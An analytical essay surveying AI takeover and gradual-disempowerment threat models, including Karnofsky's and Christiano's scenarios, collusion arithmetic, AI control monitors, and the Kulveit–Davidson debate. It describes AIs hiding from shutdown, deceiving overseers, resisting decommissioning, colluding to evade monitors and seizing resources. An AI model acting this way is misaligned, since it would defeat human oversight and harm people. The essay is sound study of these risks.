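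People could try to switch off the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky thought the AIs would first look for a "headquarters", meaning property and computers safe from shutdown. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting these for them. They might also exploit security flaws in a company's servers while appearing to still work for the company. In the meantime they would mostly behave well, as people do before a revolution, so their numbers and responsibilities would keep growing.

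Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help. If few AIs were running and most of the world's computers were free, a single escaped AI could copy itself onto those computers with little competition. Karnofsky's argument therefore also applies to a single escaped AI, although it would have to make many copies of itself before it could overpower humanity.

Karnofsky's argument, like Sotala's, did not require any AI to be much more capable than a person. In terms of the crude model of power from earlier, he claimed only that the AIs' combined power could exceed humanity's, which matters only if they are on the same side. He openly assumed that they would be, asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept designing AI systems that coordinated to overthrow humanity. He left why they would do so to later posts. He noted that the systems could coordinate by opening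 email accounts and writing to each other, which explains how they could communicate but not why systems with different owners and tasks would pursue the same goal.

### Influence-seekers that turn at the same time

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) gave a more detailed account of how many AI systems could go wrong together. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotype of a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. The first half of his post is about a society steered by easily measured goals, and the second half is about AI systems that seek influence.

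Developers produce an AI system by searching through an enormous number of ways it could behave and keeping those that score well. Some of these may amount to pursuing influence. A system that pursues influence will also score well, because performing well gets people to deploy and trust it. Developers therefore cannot use the score alone to distinguish it from a system that shares their goals. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they also reward a system for seeming honest, whether or not it is.

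Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from faking them. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He considered it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

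People would try to detect and remove influence-seeking AI systems, a defense Christiano compared to an immune system. This works only while the detector is more sophisticated than the system it checks. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the detectors have to be AI systems too, and the same training pressure could make them seek influence.

In the scenario, the influence-seekers at first gain most by being useful. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists attempts to decommission it. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to pay for a more thorough solution.

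The danger becomes acute once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Before that point, people would probably restore order and remove an influence-seeker that misbehaved. Past it, an influence-seeker may gain more by securing influence after a collapse than by continuing to behave well. This change affects all the influence-seekers at about the same time, so they could turn against people together without communicating. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, the disruption would put others in situations unlike those in their training, and many of those would fail too.

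In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems can overpower humanity without conspiring, much as depositors can bring down a bank. Each depositor withdraws money because the others seem about to, and bad news prompts them all to start at the same time. But a bank run depends on depositors wanting their money for themselves and knowing that the bank cannot pay everybody. The AI systems must likewise judge correctly that society is too fragile to recover. If some of them move too soon, they give people a warning that the scenario assumes people never got.

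Christiano also described a takeover with no visible collapse. In his scenario, military leaders find that automated forces ignore an order, and their orders in response fail too. Such a takeover could be bloodless, but it would still depend on force, because AI systems would by then control the weapons and police that people would need to regain power.

No single system in this scenario has to be stronger than humanity. But the systems must be able to deceive their overseers, and people must be unable to manage without them. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have created a collective system much more powerful than humans, which could stop them from undoing the change.

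Christiano's scenario also assumes that many organisations deploy AI widely before it becomes dangerous. He said he would expect something closer to the stereotype if takeoff were fast enough, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory. He therefore kept Bostrom's scenario for a fast takeoff and offered his own for a slower one.

### How many systems would have to join?

The crude model can show how much agreement among AI systems a collective takeover requires. Let *A* be the total power of all AI systems, *h* the power of humanity and *s* the share of AI power that joins the takeover. If the remaining AI systems defend people, the takeover succeeds when

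*sA* > *h* + (1 − *s*)*A*, or equivalently *s* > ½ + *h*/(2*A*).

If the remaining systems stand aside, the condition is only *s* > *h*/*A*.

| Total AI power compared with humanity's | Share that must join if the rest defend people | Share that must join if the rest stand aside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | more than 75% | more than 50% |
| 5 times | more than 60% | more than 20% |
| 10 times | more than 55% | more than 10% |
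| 100 times | more than 50.5% | more than 1% |

If the remaining AI systems defend people, a takeover always requires systems that hold more than half of all AI power, however strong AI becomes. If the remaining systems stand aside, the required share shrinks towards zero as AI grows stronger. What the other systems do therefore matters more and more, and an AI that merely refuses to take part in a takeover offers people little protection.

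The model assumes that power adds up and that attack is no easier than defence. If a small group could release a pathogen that nobody could stop, the required share would be much lower. The model also treats the systems that join a takeover as a bloc. When a takeover succeeds, that bloc has the power over everyone else that Bostrom attributed to one AI. People would already have lost even if the bloc fell apart the next day.

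### Why separate systems might act together

The simplest reason to expect AI systems to act together is that many of them could be copies of one model. Software is easy to duplicate, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. The copies share the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

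Whether AI systems are copies of one model matters most for shared failures, which require no agreement between the systems. If 100 independently built systems each have a 1% chance of mishandling some rare event, the chance that all of them will is practically zero. If they are copies of one model and the event exposes a shared flaw, the chance is about 1%. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of networks of similar AI systems. But a shared failure could black out a power grid without giving any AI control. It becomes a takeover only if the failing systems keep control afterwards, as Christiano's influence-seekers would.

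Whether copies of an AI system would deliberately cooperate depends on their goals. If two copies both have the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the universe, their goals don't conflict, because it makes no difference which copy makes the paperclips. If each copy's goal is to get the highest score on its own task, they may compete even though their weights are identical. Identical weights therefore guarantee identical goals only if those goals don't refer to the particular copy or its instructions.

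Copies of an AI may still find it easier to trust one another. An AI that knows its counterpart reasons as it does can expect it to make the same decision, so it has less reason to fear betrayal. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions such correlated reasoning as a possible justification for favouring one's own kind. The researchers tested how five models treat other AI agents, for instance whether they comfort an agent in distress or give up computing time for it. Claude and Gemini were more considerate towards members of their own model family, while Grok was less considerate towards other Groks. The researchers could not say what caused these preferences, and they stress that nobody has established a link in current models between such consideration and collusion against people.

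Systems from different companies could also resemble one another because developers use similar data and methods. Training could make cooperation a general habit. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to organise groups of agents and would instead train the agents for teamwork. An agent that learns to help its teammates might help them with things its developer never intended.

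Investigators have already seen unauthorised cooperation among about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate environments in July 2026, as Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offered three hypotheses for why these agents readily helped each other, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). They may have given in to pressure from other agents because developers train AI to be agreeable. They may have picked up patterns of solidarity from human writing, or training that rewards a group for a shared result may have taught them to sacrifice themselves for it. None of these hypotheses requires the agents to share a long-term goal, and agreeableness could equally make an agent obey a person who told it to stop.

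AI systems with conflicting goals could still share an interest in escaping human control, since people can shut down or retrain any of them. Each might prefer dividing the world with other AIs to letting humans change its goals. This is the most general reason to expect an alliance, because it applies even to systems whose designs are completely different. But it applies only to systems that have long-term goals, expect people to frustrate those goals, and believe they would do better under the other AIs. An AI that expects a stronger ally to eliminate it after they win has no reason to prefer that ally to its current owners.

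### Why they might not

Critics of takeover scenarios often argue that companies and governments will each have their own AI systems, which should produce a balance of power. Karnofsky replied that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the AIs' total resources compared with humans'. His reply is correct if the AIs cooperate, but the critics doubt that they would. Competing owners have strong reasons to prevent their systems from cooperating. For example, a bank that found its trading system helping a rival's would try to replace it, even if the bank had never considered the risk of an AI takeover.

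Owners can also give copies of the same model conflicting tasks. In an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages, without telling any of them about the others. Although the copies had the same weights, they took each other's interference for deliberate obstruction and began disabling each other's accounts, in what the researchers called a "turf war". The experiment is weaker evidence about systems that know about one another and have time to negotiate. Anthropic also found collusion in its research on groups of agents, so the agents did not simply lack the ability to cooperate.

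Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure among AI agents. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, *conflict* when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and *collusion* when agents cooperate in ways people don't want. To take over deliberately, AI systems would have to collude while avoiding miscoordination and conflict. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool, but do worse when they have to deal with each other as lasting equals with their own goals. This weakness makes them less dangerous as a group, but it also makes them less useful, so developers have commercial reasons to fix it.

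People can also use AI systems to watch other AI systems. In research on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI safe even if it is misaligned, a developer typically has one model check another's work. Cassel and colleagues note that this would fail mainly if the monitor sided with the model it was monitoring. Conspirators would have to win over every monitor, or at least avoid all the ones that might report them. If 1,000 systems know of a plan and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Bostrom thought human conspirators faced this difficulty and a single unified AI did not. The calculation assumes independence, though, and 1,000 copies that reason alike may all keep the secret or all reveal it.

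Self-interest can hold a conspiracy together as well as break it up. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can be an equilibrium in repeated games, meaning no participant gains by abandoning it alone. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 per round by keeping prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 that round, but both earn only 1 in each later round. Over three rounds, a seller who keeps the bargain earns 9 and one who cheats at the start earns 7. Competition authorities try to break up such arrangements by offering leniency to the first member who confesses, and developers could similarly reward an AI that reports a plot.

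A single event decides a takeover, so the participants, unlike members of a price cartel, cannot build trust through repeated attempts. The winner may also have nothing more to fear from its partners. Evidence that trading programs can learn to keep prices high therefore shows that AI systems can collude, but not that they would trust each other with their survival.

Hardly any tests address this question directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or are inclined to do. Developers usually test one agent at a time, which reveals little about how a thousand would behave together.

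### Would rival AIs make people safer?

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argued in *The Polarity Problem* that people are probably safer if several superintelligences survive than if only one does. They considered AIs that seek power and can plan with an understanding of how to gain and keep it, a concept they took from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Suppose each such AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions with unaligned AIs, as small countries do in international politics.

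Whether an aligned tenth of AIs could protect humanity depends on what the other 90% do. In the crude model, if the 90% unite and the aligned tenth defends people, the takeover succeeds once total AI power exceeds 1.25 times humanity's. If AIs together have ten times humanity's power, a coalition with just over 20% of AI power would win even if the remaining 70% stood aside. The aligned tenth could therefore save humanity only if the other AIs were badly divided or some of them also chose to defend humans.

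Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also asked whether several AIs would survive in the first place. In their model, the leading AI prepares an attack while a follower, which started later, prepares a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the follower starts 60 days behind and an attack takes about 6 days, the leader almost certainly wins. If the follower starts 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3 days, the leader's chance is about 0.3%, after allowing for some uncertainty in each figure. In this model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect the leader's chance, because both AIs go through it. Whether the takeoff accelerates doesn't matter either, because a completed defence works however strong the attacker is. Bostrom had argued that an accelerating takeoff would widen the leader's advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accepted that the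 shape of the takeoff could matter if strength affected the chance of success.

They thought a single winner was fairly likely in the two-AI case, because an attacker on a computer network has to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. With more competitors, a single winner becomes less likely, because an AI must defeat every rival. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of beating them all. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

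Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein applied the model to fights between AIs, but not to a conflict between AIs and humans, which they thought would be more like a conventional war. The AIs that survive could still combine against people. The model also assumes that AIs cannot settle their differences by bargaining. To defend this assumption, the two philosophers cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight when they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Concessions by a weaker AI may only make it easier for a stronger one to attack later.

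The same obstacles would make it hard for AIs to maintain an alliance against humanity, although a brief one might be enough. But AIs that cannot keep agreements are also more likely to fight each other, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged that people could be the "civilian casualties" of a long war between them. If such wars were frequent enough, taking one chance on a single AI being aligned might be safer. AIs that bargain well would avoid these wars, but they could also more easily agree on a world without human control.

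A wider variety of AI systems would probably make a joint takeover harder, since the systems would share fewer flaws and have less reason to trust each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favoured variety on different grounds, arguing that it could make trade between AIs more profitable and make it harder for one AI to disable all the others. But they also thought that the more the systems differ, the less likely it is that one method will align them all, so developers who wanted the protection of variety would have to solve the alignment problem several times.

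## Could humanity lose control without any AI trying to take it?

In a collective takeover, AI systems pursue their own aims, and people are an obstacle. Other writers think humanity could lose control even if no AI system sought power. In their scenarios, companies, governments and consumers keep choosing machines over people because the machines do the job better or more cheaply, until people have little say in how the world is run. The name for this, *gradual disempowerment*, comes from a 2025 paper, but Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had already described much of the idea.

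### Steering by what is easy to measure

The first half of *What failure looks like* begins by distinguishing goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. This method doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps far more with persuading Bob than with informing him.

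Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. Better policing that prevented 100 crimes would cut reports from 600 to 540. Making crimes harder to report, so that only 40% of victims did so, would cut reports to 400 without preventing any crime. A search for the policy that most reduces reports would therefore select the harder reporting system.

Christiano expected gaps like this to open throughout society. Companies would at first make profits by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors who wanted their money to change the world would have advisers who persuaded them that it had, whether or not it had. Laws would become better at seeming to solve problems. People would notice some of this and correct the measures. But as the world grew more complicated, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and would have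 to judge that AI by some other measure. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might be no moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such halfway states are unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who could no longer undo it would soon lose almost everything else, because AI would control the armies. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow, perhaps within about a year, although some readers thought the process would end quietly. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. His account explains how people could lose the ability to steer society without any AI seeking power,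 but he did not expect that situation to last long.

### Competition that continues whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the danger may lie more in a process than in any of the agents in it. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also hardly matters who walks in front.

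In his main story, the "Production Web", technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that let it make most of their decisions close deals faster, so the others have to follow. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need no input from anyone else. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and the courts look for harm to consumers and find none. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, everybody depends on the factories and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out because the machines do not need them.

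Critch then varied the story. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries relax theirs or decline. The ending stays the same because competition removes slower producers, whoever they are. Correcting or closing one company would not help much if another took its place. Critch wanted developers to build AI systems that care about human survival, and he also wanted to weaken the competitive pressure.

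Readers of the post asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would go on producing things that killed them. The question arises because the companies' real objectives in the story are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productivity, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. One possible answer is that boards give up oversight a little at a time. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week gets a company that does what it wants but reacts slowly. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one, so they all stop. How much oversight they give up depends on how much speed a company loses by keeping people in charge. If the AI can make the same deals at the same speed and explain them afterwards, boards have little reason to give up oversight.

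In Critch's fastest version, which takes little more than a year, automated organisations send lethal drones to pressure some heads of state to give up nuclear weapons. The slower versions involve no such deliberate coercion.

### Control that comes from being needed

The fullest version of the argument is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They presented it at a leading machine-learning conference that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It consists of six claims:

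1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape our future, and on the whole they give people what they want. Nothing about the systems guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways. They act on them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also have implicit influence because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
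4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If misalignment grows in all of them, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events. In the extreme case, they could not even keep themselves alive.

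"Alignment" here means how far a system, whether an AI or an economy, satisfies what people want. An economy can be reasonably aligned in this sense and still be unjust.

The second claim is the most original part of the argument. If a government treats its doctors badly, they may strike, emigrate or persuade their children to study something else. The government then has to treat them better, even if it does not care about them and they never win a vote. People rarely notice this kind of influence because no society has ever existed without it. Even regimes that committed genocide needed people to work and fight for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. An economy that ran on AI would not have this limit on how badly it could treat people.

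### How capable would AI have to be?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become more competitive than people in almost all of society's roles, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. They do not assume that capability jumps suddenly, or that AI systems coordinate or seek power.

The relevant comparison is between an AI and a person who could do the same job, on price as well as quality. No AI has to be stronger than its rivals or than humanity. An AI tutor that teaches 90% as well as a human one for 1% of the fee might attract most of the pupils. In this respect, the premise assumes less than Bostrom's does, and less than Karnofsky's claim that AIs could defeat everybody by force.

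Losing control this way would require AI to replace people very broadly, because people who fill a few essential roles can have a lot of influence. In January 2019, the absence of a handful of air traffic controllers disrupted flights on the American east coast, and a 35-day federal government shutdown ended the same day. If AI took over 95% of jobs but the world could not run without the other 5%, the people doing that 5% could still bring it to a halt. Even if they used that power only for themselves, humanity as a whole would not have lost its implicit control.

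The argument also depends on AI improving until few such roles are left. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption shared by gradual scenarios, including the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. If progress paused for a long time, for technical or political reasons, people could still be needed until it resumed.

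People could lose some influence well before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's editors accept nearly everything an assistant proposes, and the newspaper becomes cheaper and quicker than its rivals. If the assistant's choices express values the editors would reject on reflection, the newspaper will spread those values even though people still hold every job.

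### Who would own the machines?

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer earns one too. If AI does the work instead, most households lose their main source of income.

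Several pressures favour this change. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to one that doesn't. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. People may also stop training for some jobs before AI can do them. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has less reason to spend those years learning how. If hospitals then cannot find enough radiologists, they will need the AI more.

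Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted that human wages would disappear but did not accept that humanity would lose its economic power. By default, people own the data centres and the robots. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they earn wages, developers can quickly run more copies, which could push an AI's pay down to roughly the cost of running it, and governments could tax the rest. Competition doesn't require an AI to own anything either, because a person can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and keep the proceeds.

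This is a good objection to the economic part of the argument, but it offers little to people who own almost nothing. Davidson himself expected economic power to become much more concentrated. In the comments on his post, Kulveit replied that ownership is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on a state to enforce it. Another commenter pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The same commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A stock-market listing would remove that obstacle, but many people would still have little to invest.

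Davidson identified two ways AI systems could come to control resources without taking them by force. The law might let AIs earn and keep money, or people might leave more and more decisions about spending and production to AIs that represent them badly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, describes something close to the first. It proposes that AI agents operate through a special kind of company with a human owner, and notes that an owner might choose to pay a successful AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. This would be a sensible business decision for the owner, even though it would move a little wealth out of human control.

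### Richer with a smaller share

Wealth can shift in this way without making anyone poorer. Suppose people direct 90% of the world's wealth, and AI systems direct the other 10% towards things that nobody wants. People spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so theirs grows by 10%. After 47 years, each side has half of the total, and people are ten times as rich as at the start. After 94 years, people are about a hundred times as rich but have only a tenth of the total.

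In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even become much richer, while losing their share of influence. The economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but a growing part of it might be building computers for calculations that serve no human purpose.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, mainly because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If a household's income doubles while the price of food rises twelvefold, food that used to take 10% of its income now takes 60%. Businesses may also stop maintaining the farms and supply chains that people rely on if selling to AI-run companies pays better.

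Some people think growth would prevent this, because a large enough economy could feed everybody with a tiny fraction of its output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that growth gives an AI that does not care about people no reason to set that fraction aside. This is true, but it matters only if such an AI decides how to use the output. If people decide, even a few generous owners could keep everyone alive while giving up little themselves. Relative disempowerment therefore leads to absolute disempowerment only if people have already lost control of most decisions, or if the remaining owners are indifferent to everyone else.

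### Culture without a need for people

Throughout history, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. AI could remove that check, because once it does the work, a society could embrace ideas that are terrible for people without becoming less productive. Davidson, who was sceptical about much of the paper, thought this was a great point.

AI could also produce most culture. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, which changes what people want. The same techniques later influence elections. No AI system in the scenario has political ambitions, and each company is only trying to keep its audience.

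Davidson thought that customers would limit this. He argued that if people still have most of the money, producers must sell them what they want, and that people visibly harmed by AI content will lose status while others copy those who are doing well. Kulveit replied that this takes preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He pointed out that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion in the United States, including the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as they are. Davidson answered that humans would own the AIs that produce culture, so they would still control what shapes their preferences. But Kulveit's example shows that cultural influence does not have to follow wealth.

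Another commenter doubted that the side with the most content would win. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, although he was hostile to its privileges, because the aristocracy had no defender who was nearly as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap, so even if supporters of AI rule paid for 99% of all content and their opponents for 1%, the opponents might still be able to afford writing that was just as engaging. People could then choose what they found more convincing. This reply works best for open political argument, where readers know there are two sides. It is less reassuring about an AI companion or a news feed that slowly changes its user's tastes, since the user may never look for an alternative.

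### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over what they think and do.

Countries with large oil incomes are a partial precedent. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norwegians still do most of the work in their country, and the state still collects income tax from them, so Norway is not an example of a government that doesn't need its people at all.

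Every oil state has also needed human soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. An automated force would not refuse unless someone had designed it to.

*How to Count AIs* argues that voters could remedy most kinds of disempowerment through politics, because they will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit thinks people may keep this power formally but lose it in practice. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain what existing ones mean. He compared such politicians to the British king, who has practically no say over the taxes that officials collect in his name.

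A commenter on Davidson's post objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and subtly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and after the French beheaded Louis XVI, it became easier for Parliament to gain the rest of the king's power peacefully. If AI followed this pattern, AIs would have to seize power violently in some countries before others surrendered without a fight, which is much closer to a conventional takeover. The history does show that an office can survive long after its power has gone, but it gives less support to the idea that the power could disappear with nobody trying to take it, since Parliament and the rebels acted deliberately.

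*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a condition for when people's bargaining position protects them:

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need

Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and an AI that took that share would lose 2% by losing their cooperation and 4% in the conflict. It would lose 6% to gain 5%, so it would do better to leave people their share. If the AI no longer needed people's cooperation, it would lose only the 4% and would gain by taking their resources. The paper acknowledges that laws would protect people if they still bound the AI after people had lost this leverage, so the disagreement is about whether such laws could last. The calculation assumes an AI that wants the resources people have, so it describes a misaligned AI better than a company's obedient software.

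### How a loss in one place spreads

People might try to use one system to repair another, for example by voting for taxes that pay everyone an income. The fifth of the six claims is that this might fail because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising. Friendlier laws and public opinion then let them replace more workers, which brings in more money for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes the process much harder to resist than a loss of influence in the economy alone.

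How much harder depends on the strength of the links. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 points, they lose 10 of them in the economy, and every loss causes a further loss elsewhere that is *k* times as large. The total is then

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10/(1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, people lose 20 points in total and the process stops. If it is 0.9, they lose all 100. Links between the systems always make an initial loss worse, but they lead to complete disempowerment only if they are strong or if new losses keep coming. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is qualitative, so we can't use it to determine which of these cases applies.

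The links could also work in people's favour. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another in check, given that all three start out serving people fairly well. Voters who own shares and distrust AI could elect governments that protect both their property and their media. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the opposite could easily happen, and was most worried that people would come to believe in giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage this belief even while people still had plenty of money, but thought the belief would be dangerous mainly if the AI was misaligned.

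### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

If developers learn to build AI that tells the truth and does what its user wants, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control. Davidson could not see why they would carry on if the answer was yes. They are a small group who will deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them negotiate. He concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

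Kulveit disagreed about what alignment would achieve. He took it to mean that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and he thought this would not be enough because the government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution. In his view, the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. AI that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asked why officials would not notice that the AI was working around them and change its goals. This objection is strongest for a head of government with a clear legal right to give orders, and weaker for a large bureaucracy in which nobody has the authority to change the organisation's overall goals.

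Honest advice may also not be enough if the client has other priorities. The co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it likes with what they leave behind. If some accept, the others come under pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Even if leaders agree that cooperation would be better for everyone, they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

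Ordinary people would have advisers too, but probably worse ones. A tenant with a free assistant might face a landlord who spends a thousand times as much on computing power for the same dispute. The assistant would help the tenant, but the tenant's position relative to the landlord could still weaken every year. Public rules could limit this inequality, but people would need to pass them while they still had enough influence.

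Davidson also tried to build the best case for the view he doubted. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are not fully aligned, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. They give users a little of what those users want and divert more than 99% of the resources to worthless projects. Users prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies stop offering blunter ones. People also adopt new ideologies in which it is fine for AI to follow its own preferences. Some sensible people still invest their money and keep some control for a time, but they are a shrinking minority and have to use misaligned AI to hold on to their share.

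Davidson found this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Large cultural changes often happen because an older generation dies, and he did not expect that in this future. He also doubted that AI could stay half-aligned for long, since people could set millions of AI researchers, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a human, to work on the problem for years. He thought these researchers would either solve it or be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work, in which case the scenario would involve the power-seeking AI it was meant to exclude. He also considered that their work might fail because it may be very hard to specify what people would want on reflection, especially as the AI's activities become more complex.

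### When is losing influence a catastrophe?

If people lost most of their influence, they might be glad of it. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under the expert management of benevolent AI. Davidson thought that if AI were aligned and more competent than people, it could be a grave mistake not to hand it control. He compared human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

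Kulveit and colleagues would call even a comfortable form of disempowerment a great loss if people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. Most of what humanity might have done with its future would then never happen. But if AI used those resources as people would have wanted, little of that potential would be lost, and the remaining question would be whether self-government matters for its own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that any assessment of disempowerment involves such judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose influence counts.

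Under a more practical test in the same paper, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People routinely delegate decisions without meeting this test, because they can still change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. A country that lets AI run its hospitals has delegated a task if it could still replace the system with another one or with doctors. If it closed its medical schools thirty years ago and every alternative system comes from the same supplier, it may have lost control of its hospitals, even if patients are healthier than ever.

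## Does the danger need AI that could overpower people at all?

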